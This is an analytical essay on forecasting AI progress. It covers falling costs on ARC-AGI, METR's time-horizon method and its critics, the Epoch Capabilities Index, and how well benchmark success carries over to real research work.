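| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
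|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The price of scoring at least 87.5% fell about 228,000-fold in 19 months, halving roughly every month. By November 2026, the leading models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, so the test no longer distinguishes between them.

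The starting price is only an estimate, because OpenAI never sold the preview. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that ARC Prize first put the cost of the larger run at around $3,000 a puzzle, then raised this to perhaps $30,000. The current figure of $4,560 uses the price of o3-pro, a related product. The o3 that customers could buy in April 2025 was a different model and scored only 53% at medium effort, according to The Decoder. But a tenfold error in the starting price equals only 3.3 halvings, which take less than four months at this pace.

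The choice of starting run makes a bigger difference. The price fell from $26 to $0.02, or about 86-fold a year, when measured from the six-attempt run, and about 2,100-fold a year when measured from the 1,024-attempt run. The larger run was a very inefficient way to gain 12 percentage points. Each attempt took about 56,000 tokens and cost about $4.45. If DeepSeek's model needed only one attempt, a factor of 1,024 in the price decline from the larger run came from dropping the extra attempts, and the cost of a single attempt fell about 220-fold, or 29-fold a year.

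Vahdati and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-5.2 Pro, which cost 390 times less than the larger o3 run. They think the saving came largely from running fewer attempts in parallel, not from a breakthrough in reasoning. That seems to understate the model's improvement. The o3 preview lost 12 points when it made fewer attempts, but GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher than the larger o3 run, so it must have gotten more right per attempt.

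### Price declines on other tests

Epoch AI tracked how quickly the price of matching earlier models' scores fell on six benchmarks over three years. The annual decline ranged from 9-fold (halving every 3.8 months) to 900-fold (halving every 1.2 months), depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold each year, halving every 2.3 months. The fastest declines were all recent, and Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

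*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates a slower decline, typically 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. The rate can vary widely even between tests in the same subject. The paper cites an earlier estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024, a harder math contest.

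Prices per token (the unit in which companies charge for AI) fall more slowly than any of these. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that they halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. A mid-range model of 2026 is much better than one of 2023, so these figures track the price of an improving product. They also don't account for changes in how many tokens a model needs. *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (gu-log, 2026) gives an example from Epoch AI in which OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score.

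### Why the price falls

Better hardware explains little of the decline. Crox checked Davidson's model using a range in which a dollar buys 1.35 to 1.6 times as much computation each year. At that rate, hardware would have cut the price of the ARC-AGI-1 score by about half over those 19 months.

To isolate the contribution of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can offer the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they estimated that algorithms improved about 3-fold a year. Hardware improved 1.4-fold a year, so together they account for a 4.2-fold yearly fall in price. The overall fall was 5- to 10-fold a year, which leaves a factor of 1.2 to 2.4 for competition and everything else.

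*How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* also suggests that cheap open models may have forced other companies to lower their prices. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, prices for open models fell less than prices overall, and at more similar rates across score levels. If competition explains this difference, some of the fastest declines came from shrinking profit margins, which can't keep shrinking indefinitely. Forecasters who extend such a decline for several years will expect prices to fall too fast.

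Smaller models can also save money, though one may match a larger model's score without matching its ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that solved about 76% of the 400 public puzzles. Training it and generating the answers took a little over four hours on one chip. If the chip costs $3 an hour, that comes to about three cents a puzzle. The model was built only for these puzzles and can't do anything else, and it solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test.

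Systems also tend to score higher on public puzzles than on unpublished ones. Vahdati and colleagues found an average gap of 10.8 points among systems that reported both scores. They add that even for large models, nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from better reasoning rather than from tuning to the test or having seen similar puzzles. DeepSeek V4 Flash is better evidence that the general ability got cheaper, because it is a general-purpose model. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that outside evaluators rated the model level with proprietary models that cost much more per task.

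### How long open models take to catch up

DeepSeek V4 Flash is also open, so its scores help show how far open models lag behind the leading companies' models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives more evidence from a contest whose winning systems are all open source and run offline. The contest uses its own private puzzles, so its scores are only roughly comparable with the others.

| Leading result | Open system that matched it | Lag |
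|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1: o3 preview, 87.5%, December 2024 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 89.0%, July 2026 | at most 19 months |
| ARC-AGI-2: GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2%, December 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 61.4%, July 2026 | at most 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-2: Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6%, February 2026 | contest winner Fields Model, 91.25%, December 2026 | about 10 months |

The 2025 contest winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at a cost ARC Prize estimated to be $0.20 a puzzle. A year later, four teams passed 85%.

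ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of simple video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. OpenAI's GPT-6 scored above 99% in September. DeepSeek's next Flash model scored 5.8% in October, and the best of Thinking Machines' small models scored 2.6% in November. Faisal reports that the winner of the open contest reached 72.6% in early December. Within three months, a team working on this one test got much of the way to the leading score, while the cheap general-purpose models scored under 6%. A forecaster needs to decide whether progress on a single test counts as catching up, or whether cheap general-purpose models must match the score too.

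### Why the best results can cost more

The price of a fixed level of ability can fall while the best available results get more expensive. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found both effects when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The new model matched the overall score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at $3.26 a task, compared with $7.63 for Fable. But it cost about 60% more than OpenAI's previous model, which scored six points lower.

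The philosopher Toby Ord argues that some of the progress on AI tests came from this extra spending on inference. A developer pays to train a model once, but someone pays for inference every time the model does a task. If each new record needs more computation per task, a chart of records shows what AI can do when spending is barely limited, and the abilities that people can afford to use may be growing more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues also find that much of the recent progress on benchmarks required more expensive models.

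Suppose AI now does the longest tasks it can manage for a tenth of what a person would charge. If the cost of such a task triples each time its length doubles, AI gets 1.5 times more expensive relative to people with every doubling. After 5.7 doublings, its longest tasks would cost as much as human work. With a doubling time of four months, that would take just under two years. (The tripling is invented for illustration.)

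METR's 2025 paper on long tasks reports that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost, so developers could spend much more on each task and the model would still be cheaper than a person. This only partly answers Ord's concern, which is about tasks at the edge of a model's range, because a model succeeds most often on tasks well within that range.

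A stronger reply is that expensive results soon become cheap, as ARC-AGI-1 shows. Money alone also isn't enough to achieve every record. ARC Prize thought that no amount of extra computation would have let GPT-4 match o3's results. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 at a cost of around $10,000. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% a few months later for about $26,000. When the test software also let it keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000.

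More reasoning made Astra cheaper to run in the first of those two set-ups. The full test cost $26,098 at the highest reasoning setting and $49,791 with reasoning turned off, presumably because planning ahead wastes fewer moves. Ord's argument fits the o3 preview's 87.5% score well but explains little of the jump on ARC-AGI-3.

Total spending can keep rising even as each task gets cheaper, because people run more and longer tasks when prices fall. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. Some users will therefore pay for an ability long before it is cheap.

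### A rule of thumb for the lag

By the doubling formula, this lag is roughly the number of price halvings between the first demonstration and a chosen price, multiplied by the halving time. The halving time has to come from other tests, because a first demonstration has no price history. Epoch AI's data ran to March 2025, according to its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, so a forecaster could have applied its rates to the o3 preview a few months after the demonstration. The price would have to halve 9.8 times to fall from $4,560 to the $5 that ARC Prize paid people, and 10.3 times to fall from $26 to $0.02.

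| Annual fall in price | Months from $4,560 to $5 | Months from $26 to $0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 37 | 39 |
| 40-fold | 22 | 23 |
| 900-fold | 12 | 13 |
| What happened | 12 to 14 | at most 19 |

Both outcomes fall within the range, but it is three years wide at one end and one year wide at the other. The 40-fold rate gave dates that were too late in both cases, although it had looked like a sensible middle value.

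A forecast that assumed a 40-fold or even a 900-fold yearly price drop would have been too late for ARC-AGI-2 as well. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% in December 2025 at $15.72 a puzzle. By the end of July 2026, the same score should have cost about $1.50 at the 40-fold rate and about $0.21 at the 900-fold rate, but DeepSeek V4 Flash scored higher for $0.04. Both examples come from versions of the same test, so they don't justify assuming a faster rate for AI in general. But they suggest that the price drops especially fast just after a record, because people who set records tend to use the most expensive settings.

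The same calculation gives a forecast for ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 99.9% on the full test in September 2026, at a cost of $18,817. If the price of that score falls a hundredfold, to $188, it should do so around May 2027 at the fastest of Epoch AI's rates of price decline, December 2027 at the middle one, or October 2028 at the slowest.

The chosen price is also debatable. Vahdati and colleagues value a person's time at $0.30 to $0.60 a puzzle, based on one or two minutes at median wages. Using $0.30 instead of $5 means the price must halve four more times, which takes about nine months at the 40-fold rate.

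The rule also needs a fixed standard of success, which is harder to set outside a test. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes an experiment in which the news site VentureBeat planted five kinds of bug in a real program and gave four AI models three tries at each. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8.90 per successful fix and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.25, but Fable succeeded in 10 of its 15 tries and DeepSeek in 4, three of them on the easiest bug. No model fixed the hardest one. DeepSeek had made easy repairs cheap, but its price per fix is almost no use for predicting when difficult repairs will become cheap.

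The rule's main limitation is that it can't predict when an ability will first appear, only when it will spread. In the spring of 2026, the leading models all scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 and nobody knew what a high score would cost, so there was no price to put into the formula. The price of solving the older puzzles had already fallen by a factor of thousands, but forecasters could not have inferred from this that a model would nearly complete the new test by September.

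## Whether long-run measures of AI capability can give dates

Forecasting when an ability will first appear requires a measure of AI progress that outlasts any single benchmark. The two main ones are METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Progress on both has been steady enough for forecasters to fit a straight line to each (on a log scale for time horizons) and extend it to predict dates. Critics doubt that equal distances along these scales represent equal amounts of progress.

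### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with self-contained software tasks that a program can score automatically. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) combined two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, with 66 new, shorter tasks. Some tasks, such as looking up a fact, take a few minutes. One of the longest requires code that matches payments across currencies and time zones without processing any of them twice. Human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes on it, according to Gary Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*.

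METR then recruits software engineers to do the tasks and times them. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task typically had about four human attempts. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow attempt does not dominate the average. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid times and used an expert's estimate instead.

Each AI system attempts the same tasks, usually several times. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success $p$ to the human time $t$:

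$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the system's ability and $\beta$ describes how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points fix the curve. They imply that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.5:

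| Human time for the task | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 167 hours (a month of work) | 11% |

A system with a horizon of nearly five hours may therefore still fail at shorter tasks. METR also ignores how long the AI takes, so the horizon does not mean that the system works for five hours.

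Finally, METR plots each system's horizon against its release date on a log scale and fits a straight line to get the doubling time.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

The table combines figures from Lee, two versions of METR's 2025 study and Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR changed its tasks during this period, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

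| Date | System | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| December 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
| April 2025 | o3 | about 110 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | roughly 16 hours |

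The 2025 study found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a forecast starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have given a horizon of about 2.7 hours a year later. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, so the forecast was too low even if the true figure was at the bottom of the interval.

The study had also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that only six data points supported this faster rate. But it turned out to be roughly right, and would have given a better forecast of 4 to 13 hours for early 2026. A forecaster in March 2025 had too little data to trust it over the longer record, which pointed to the wrong rate.

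METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR used this larger set to estimate doubling times of about 6.5 months for the whole record and 4.3 months from 2023 on. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports tenfold yearly growth since 2024, which is equivalent to a doubling time of 3.6 months.

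METR revised its measurements again in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include more open-ended ones and some that would take people far longer than the original tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement.

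### When a month-long task comes within reach

A common milestone is a month of work, or 167 hours. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and uses its central estimate and both ends of its interval.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Date if each takes 7 months | Date if each takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.1 | January 2029 | August 2027 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | April 2028 | March 2027 |
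| 66 hours | 1.3 | November 2026 | June 2026 |

With the central estimate, the choice of doubling time moves the date by 13 months. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13, and going from one end to the other moves the date by 13 months at the fast rate and 26 months at the slow one. METR researcher David Rein warned readers that the measurement behind this estimate is "extremely noisy."

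Starting from Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour time horizon gives almost the same dates, spring 2027 or spring 2028. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written when systems were weaker, used a four-month doubling time and forecast that AI would do a month of software work by the end of 2027, provided the work needed little background knowledge. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6, the same doubling time gives an earlier date, May 2027, because the newer systems were ahead of the previous trend.

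A more recent estimate is weak evidence of a slowdown. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours in late 2026. If that is a 50% horizon, it is close to the 30 hours we would expect if February's 12 hours doubled every seven months. Doubling every 3.6 months would give about 70 hours. The evidence is weak because the estimate comes from converting between two scales and February's starting figure may have been too high.

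### Whether to require 50% or 80% success

Few people would assign a month-long task to a system that fails half the time. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that when METR requires 80% success instead of 50%, systems improve at a similar rate but can complete only much shorter tasks.

If the two trends have the same slope, requiring 80% success delays every milestone by the same number of doublings. The gap between the two horizons was 3.4 doublings for Claude Opus 4.5 but only two for Claude Mythos Preview, using Naam's estimate of 4 hours for its 80% horizon. Starting from 4 hours, an AI system would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by late 2027 at the fast rate, or by mid-2029 at the slow one.

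Over short periods, the choice of success threshold can also change the apparent rate of progress. Between these two Claude models, the 50% horizon grew 3.3-fold and the 80% horizon grew about ninefold. Some of that difference must be due to noise or new tasks, since The Decoder noted that Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about the same as older models'. Measuring acceleration requires more than two systems.

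Higher success rates are even harder to use. On the fitted curve, Claude Opus 4.5 would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. It would also be very sensitive to errors in the tests. If 2% of the short tasks were faulty, no system could score 99% on them. The 50% point is the easiest to measure, though it is not the one most users care about.

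### The shortage of long tasks

METR can measure a system well only if the tasks include some that the system usually completes and others that it usually fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, and it describes even the January task set as nearly saturated.

If a system has an even chance of succeeding at each of 31 tasks of similar length, its observed success rate could easily be 18 percentage points too high or too low. On a curve as flat as Claude Opus 4.5's, that error would shift the estimated horizon by 1.8 doublings, making it 3.5 times too long or too short.

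Running the system on the same tasks again would not help much. Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. METR therefore needs more tasks, but timing four people on each of 31 month-long tasks would take about 20,700 hours, or more than ten years of one person's work.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR employee in March 2026, says that METR might be unable to make enough suitable tasks to measure AI systems through the end of the year. Its guess is that, if METR can make enough, the best systems will have horizons of more than 100 hours by then. Agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect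 but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. Such projects are unusually well specified, so they show that a system can sometimes do very long tasks, but not how often it would succeed on a fair sample of them.

### Errors in the human times

Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. If those people all took twice as long as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The doubling time would not change, because every horizon would be off by the same factor.

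In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) tested several such errors. METR treats each human task time as exact and ignores people who tried a task and failed. Counting the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. But every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date of the month-long milestone by about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one.

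ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that grows with task length. If METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest engineers, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary expert. Suppose the one-hour tasks are labelled correctly, but the tasks labelled 16 hours would take an ordinary expert 32. Going from the one-hour tasks to the 16-hour tasks would then be five doublings instead of four, and the true doubling time would be 20% shorter than the measured one. Checking for this error requires data that METR has not released.

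### Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

Marcus denies that the time a person needs for a task is a good measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested how well this measure works for AI, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it. They then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time, rather than assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time human time doubles.

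The time humans took on a task predicted its difficulty well overall, but the curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a system whose horizon rises from 4 to 15 minutes may have improved very little. The flexible curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's method on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their revised horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

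Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth was exponential. When they plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the result looked almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. The steady rise therefore seems to be a real pattern in how many of these tasks systems could solve, but the conversion to hours is less reliable.

The label matters most when a forecaster extrapolates beyond the tasks that METR has timed. The longest tasks in the January set take about 30 hours. A 167-hour task, about a month of work, is another 2.5 doublings away, and nobody knows how difficulty rises over that range. If it rises as before, those doublings take about nine months at the fast rate. If each doubling is twice as hard, they take 18 months. If difficulty is flat again over that range, systems that can do 30-hour tasks can already do month-long ones.

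Outside software, the time a task takes people may also be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that this time predicted AI success poorly on understanding videos, and another study that found the same for a wide range of economically useful tasks. So a forecaster can't assume that a doubling time for programming applies to other work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

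The Epoch Capabilities Index does not use human time at all. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains the method behind it, which gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ on the same scale. The model's expected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope $\alpha_b$ is higher for benchmarks whose questions are similarly hard, because scores on them rise more suddenly.

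Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to place the benchmarks on a common scale. In an invented example with all slopes equal to 1, an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a middle model scores 95% on the easy test and 20% on a hard one, and a new model scores 70% on the hard test. The middle model is 2.94 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1.39 below the hard test's, so the tests are 4.33 units apart. The new model is 0.85 units above the hard test's difficulty, which puts it 5.2 units above the old model, although the two were never given the same test. If the middle model had scored 97% instead of 95% on the easy test, the gap would be 5.7 units, so linking models this way requires many overlapping scores.

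The capability estimates are based on 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and leave out models with three or fewer scores. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). GPT-4's capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

To make these units easier to interpret, the paper relates them to METR's time horizons. The fitted formula, $e^{3.69C - 4.58}$ minutes, gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5. If capability rises by 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold a year and doubles every 4.1 months (the paper's main text gives about five). A 167-hour horizon corresponds to a capability of 3.74, which the trend reaches in August 2027, about two years after GPT-5. The interval for the trend gives dates from spring 2027 to early 2028.

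This date falls between the two from METR's trend, but it does not independently confirm them, because the formula was fitted to METR's horizons. The paper's forecasts for later dates also have wide margins. Its 95% interval for the time horizon in October 2028 runs from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The published index uses the same method with different units. By Naam's rule of thumb, five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch AI estimates that progress was 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared and has been 14 points a year since, so the implied doubling time fell from ten months to 4.3 months. Both long-run measures show faster progress since 2024.

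The index has weaknesses at the top of its range, where forecasters need it most. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and the researchers think this makes their method overestimate how hard those benchmarks are. A single number also can't show differences between abilities. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming test and worse on a test involving images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. A date forecast for general capability may therefore be years off for a particular skill.

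### Order without distance

Gregory Lewis raised a more basic objection that applies to both measures in a 2026 critique. He argues that they rank AI models but do not measure the distances between them. Similarly, a list of who came first, second and third in a race does not show whether the gap between first and second was larger than the gap between second and third.

The index's formula can be used to illustrate the problem. With a slope of 1, replace each capability $C$ by $A = e^{C}$ and each difficulty $D$ by $B = e^{D}$. The expected score becomes

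$$\text{score} = \frac{A}{A + B}$$

Both scales predict exactly the same scores, so no benchmark result can show which one is true. The frontier rises by 0.55 units a year on the first scale and grows 1.7-fold a year on the second. Extending a straight line on the first scale gives a 167-hour horizon in August 2027, while extending the last year's gain as a straight line on the second gives it in spring 2030.

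The best reply is that the record helps forecasters choose between the scales. Over several years, progress has been close to a straight line on the first scale and a steepening curve on the second, so a forecaster with the whole record would not draw a straight line on the second. The estimation methods did not build in this pattern, because neither METR nor the index uses release dates to estimate a model's capability. The straight lines are therefore real regularities, and forecasters can reasonably extend them for a while.

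But this only partly answers Lewis. A scale on which past progress was steady can still be stretched or compressed in the range that models have not reached yet. Nguyen and Fithian's flat region shows that this can happen even within METR's tested range. Forecasters can also, to some extent, choose a scale that makes past progress look straight. The fairest test is to fix a scale and then wait for new results. METR did this in March 2025, with mixed results. Horizons kept growing roughly exponentially, but much faster than the main forecast.

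### Gaps in the public record

Even a good capability scale does not explain why progress happens, so a forecaster also needs data on inputs such as training compute. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to forecast AI milestones from public data and found that this required strong extra assumptions. He then audited the data for 62 AI systems, up to August 2026.

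Only seven of the 62 models had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Companies that keep their models closed rarely disclose compute, and none of the closed models from 2026 in the sample had a compute estimate. All 35 open models had one, but METR had not published a time horizon for any of them. Outsiders therefore have very little data on how much a given increase in compute lengthens the time horizon of the newest systems, which they need to predict what will happen if compute grows more slowly.

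Costa also compared METR's old and new task sets, using seven systems that had results on both. Each doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). If that held for the whole record, a seven-month doubling time would become 5.8 months without any change in the AI systems. METR's estimate for the whole record changed less, from about seven months to 6.5. The comparison is imprecise with only seven systems, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31.

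The choice of scale also affects such comparisons. Costa compared scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Gains on the two tests were almost equal in log-odds, but in percentage points, scores rose about 1.3 times as fast on MMLU-Pro. This supports using log-odds, though the comparison covered only six models.

There is also little independent evidence to check METR's results against. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon work. Those 52 share tasks and methods, so an error in either could affect all of them. Costa thinks a date is meaningful only together with the version of the test, the rules for running it and the method of linking it to earlier versions, but he does not conclude that forecasting is impossible.

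### Which dates survive a change of scale

A forecast about order, such as that next year's best open model will beat this year's best closed one, does not depend on the scale, because stretching the scale does not change which model ranks higher. Stretching it also does not change whether a model has reached a milestone defined as a score on a fixed set of tasks, such as completing half of METR's 31 longest. The forecaster still has to choose a curve to predict the date, but does not have to decide what the tasks represent in human hours.

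Changing the scale also has little effect on the dates for small improvements. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the scale behind the Epoch index. Starting from GPT-5, a gain of 0.2 units takes about four months on the original scale and about six on the exponential version. But the same change of scale moves the date for month-long tasks by more than two and a half years.

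These measures can therefore barely support a date for the month-long milestone. METR's central estimates range from spring 2027 to mid-2029, depending on the doubling time and the required success rate, and all assume that tasks longer than 30 hours get harder at the same rate as shorter ones. Forecasts that require a horizon of a year, as the AI Futures Project's did in April 2026, go six doublings beyond the longest tasks in METR's January set. Their dates depend mainly on an untested assumption about how much harder a year-long task is than one that takes a few days.

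## Whether success on tests carries over to real work

A forecast that correctly dates when AI will complete month-long test tasks could still be too early for when it can do a month of real work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models scored above people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the month of that result would have learned little about when the models would become useful.

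### How test tasks differ from work

The METR study that introduced time horizons lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, and Witkin quotes this list in his criticism of the study. A program scores every task, which restricts the form of the answer and leaves less room for judgement. No task involves working or competing with other agents. Few tasks require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalize a single mistake. The task environment usually stays the same unless the AI system changes it.

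Lee adds that in a workplace, it may be unclear what needs doing, the goals may change, and people may disagree about whether the job was done well.

Automatic scoring can also miss errors that matter. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a physicist who supervised a coding agent and found an invalid physical calculation that had passed its numerical tests and so would have counted as a success on a benchmark.

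Tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train on, because reinforcement learning requires a way to reward correct answers. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found accelerating progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, and that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's November 2026 update offers similar evidence. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

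### Witkin's criticism of METR's tasks

METR rated its tasks for "messiness", using 16 features common in hard real-world work. No model in the study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin sees a strong case for treating this as METR's main result, because those tasks are closer to what software engineers do.

The 30% figure is weak evidence about later systems, because the best systems in the study had time horizons of less than two hours. If the messier tasks also took longer, models would have failed many of them because of their length alone. A forecaster also needs to know how fast scores on messy tasks are rising, which can't be determined from a single score.

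Witkin's second objection is that the models' training data may have included the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, METR's largest collection, have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in the study and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. If newer models had memorised more of this material than older ones, METR's trend would overstate progress.

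He also objects that METR paid the engineers it timed by the hour, which rewarded slow work. METR partly offset this by giving the fastest engineer on a task a bonus equal to the full hourly rate for the group's average time. Finishing first on a task that averaged four hours therefore added four hours' pay.

Fox reports in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the study's authors has answered critics of its methods and maintains that its central findings hold up. That is easier to defend for the trend than for the level, because a uniform error in the human times would leave the trend unchanged. But the trend cannot show that a system with a 12-hour horizon can do 12 hours of somebody's actual job, and testing that requires records of real work.

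### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI began publishing such records in September 2026. In its November update, OpenAI estimated how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own:

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify tasks that researchers had given to coding agents. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. The November figures use an updated method, according to the writer Ramez Naam.

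Leaving out uncertain outcomes could make the agents look better than they are if many of those outcomes contain unnoticed mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain errors that take people substantial effort to correct.

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar uses broader categories and reports success rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

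These differences make the overall trend hard to interpret, because the mix of tasks can change. If a quarter of all tasks shifted from writing code for finished models to monitoring training runs, the average success rate would rise by 13.5 percentage points without any improvement in the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise. The trend could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers delegated harder work as the agents got better.

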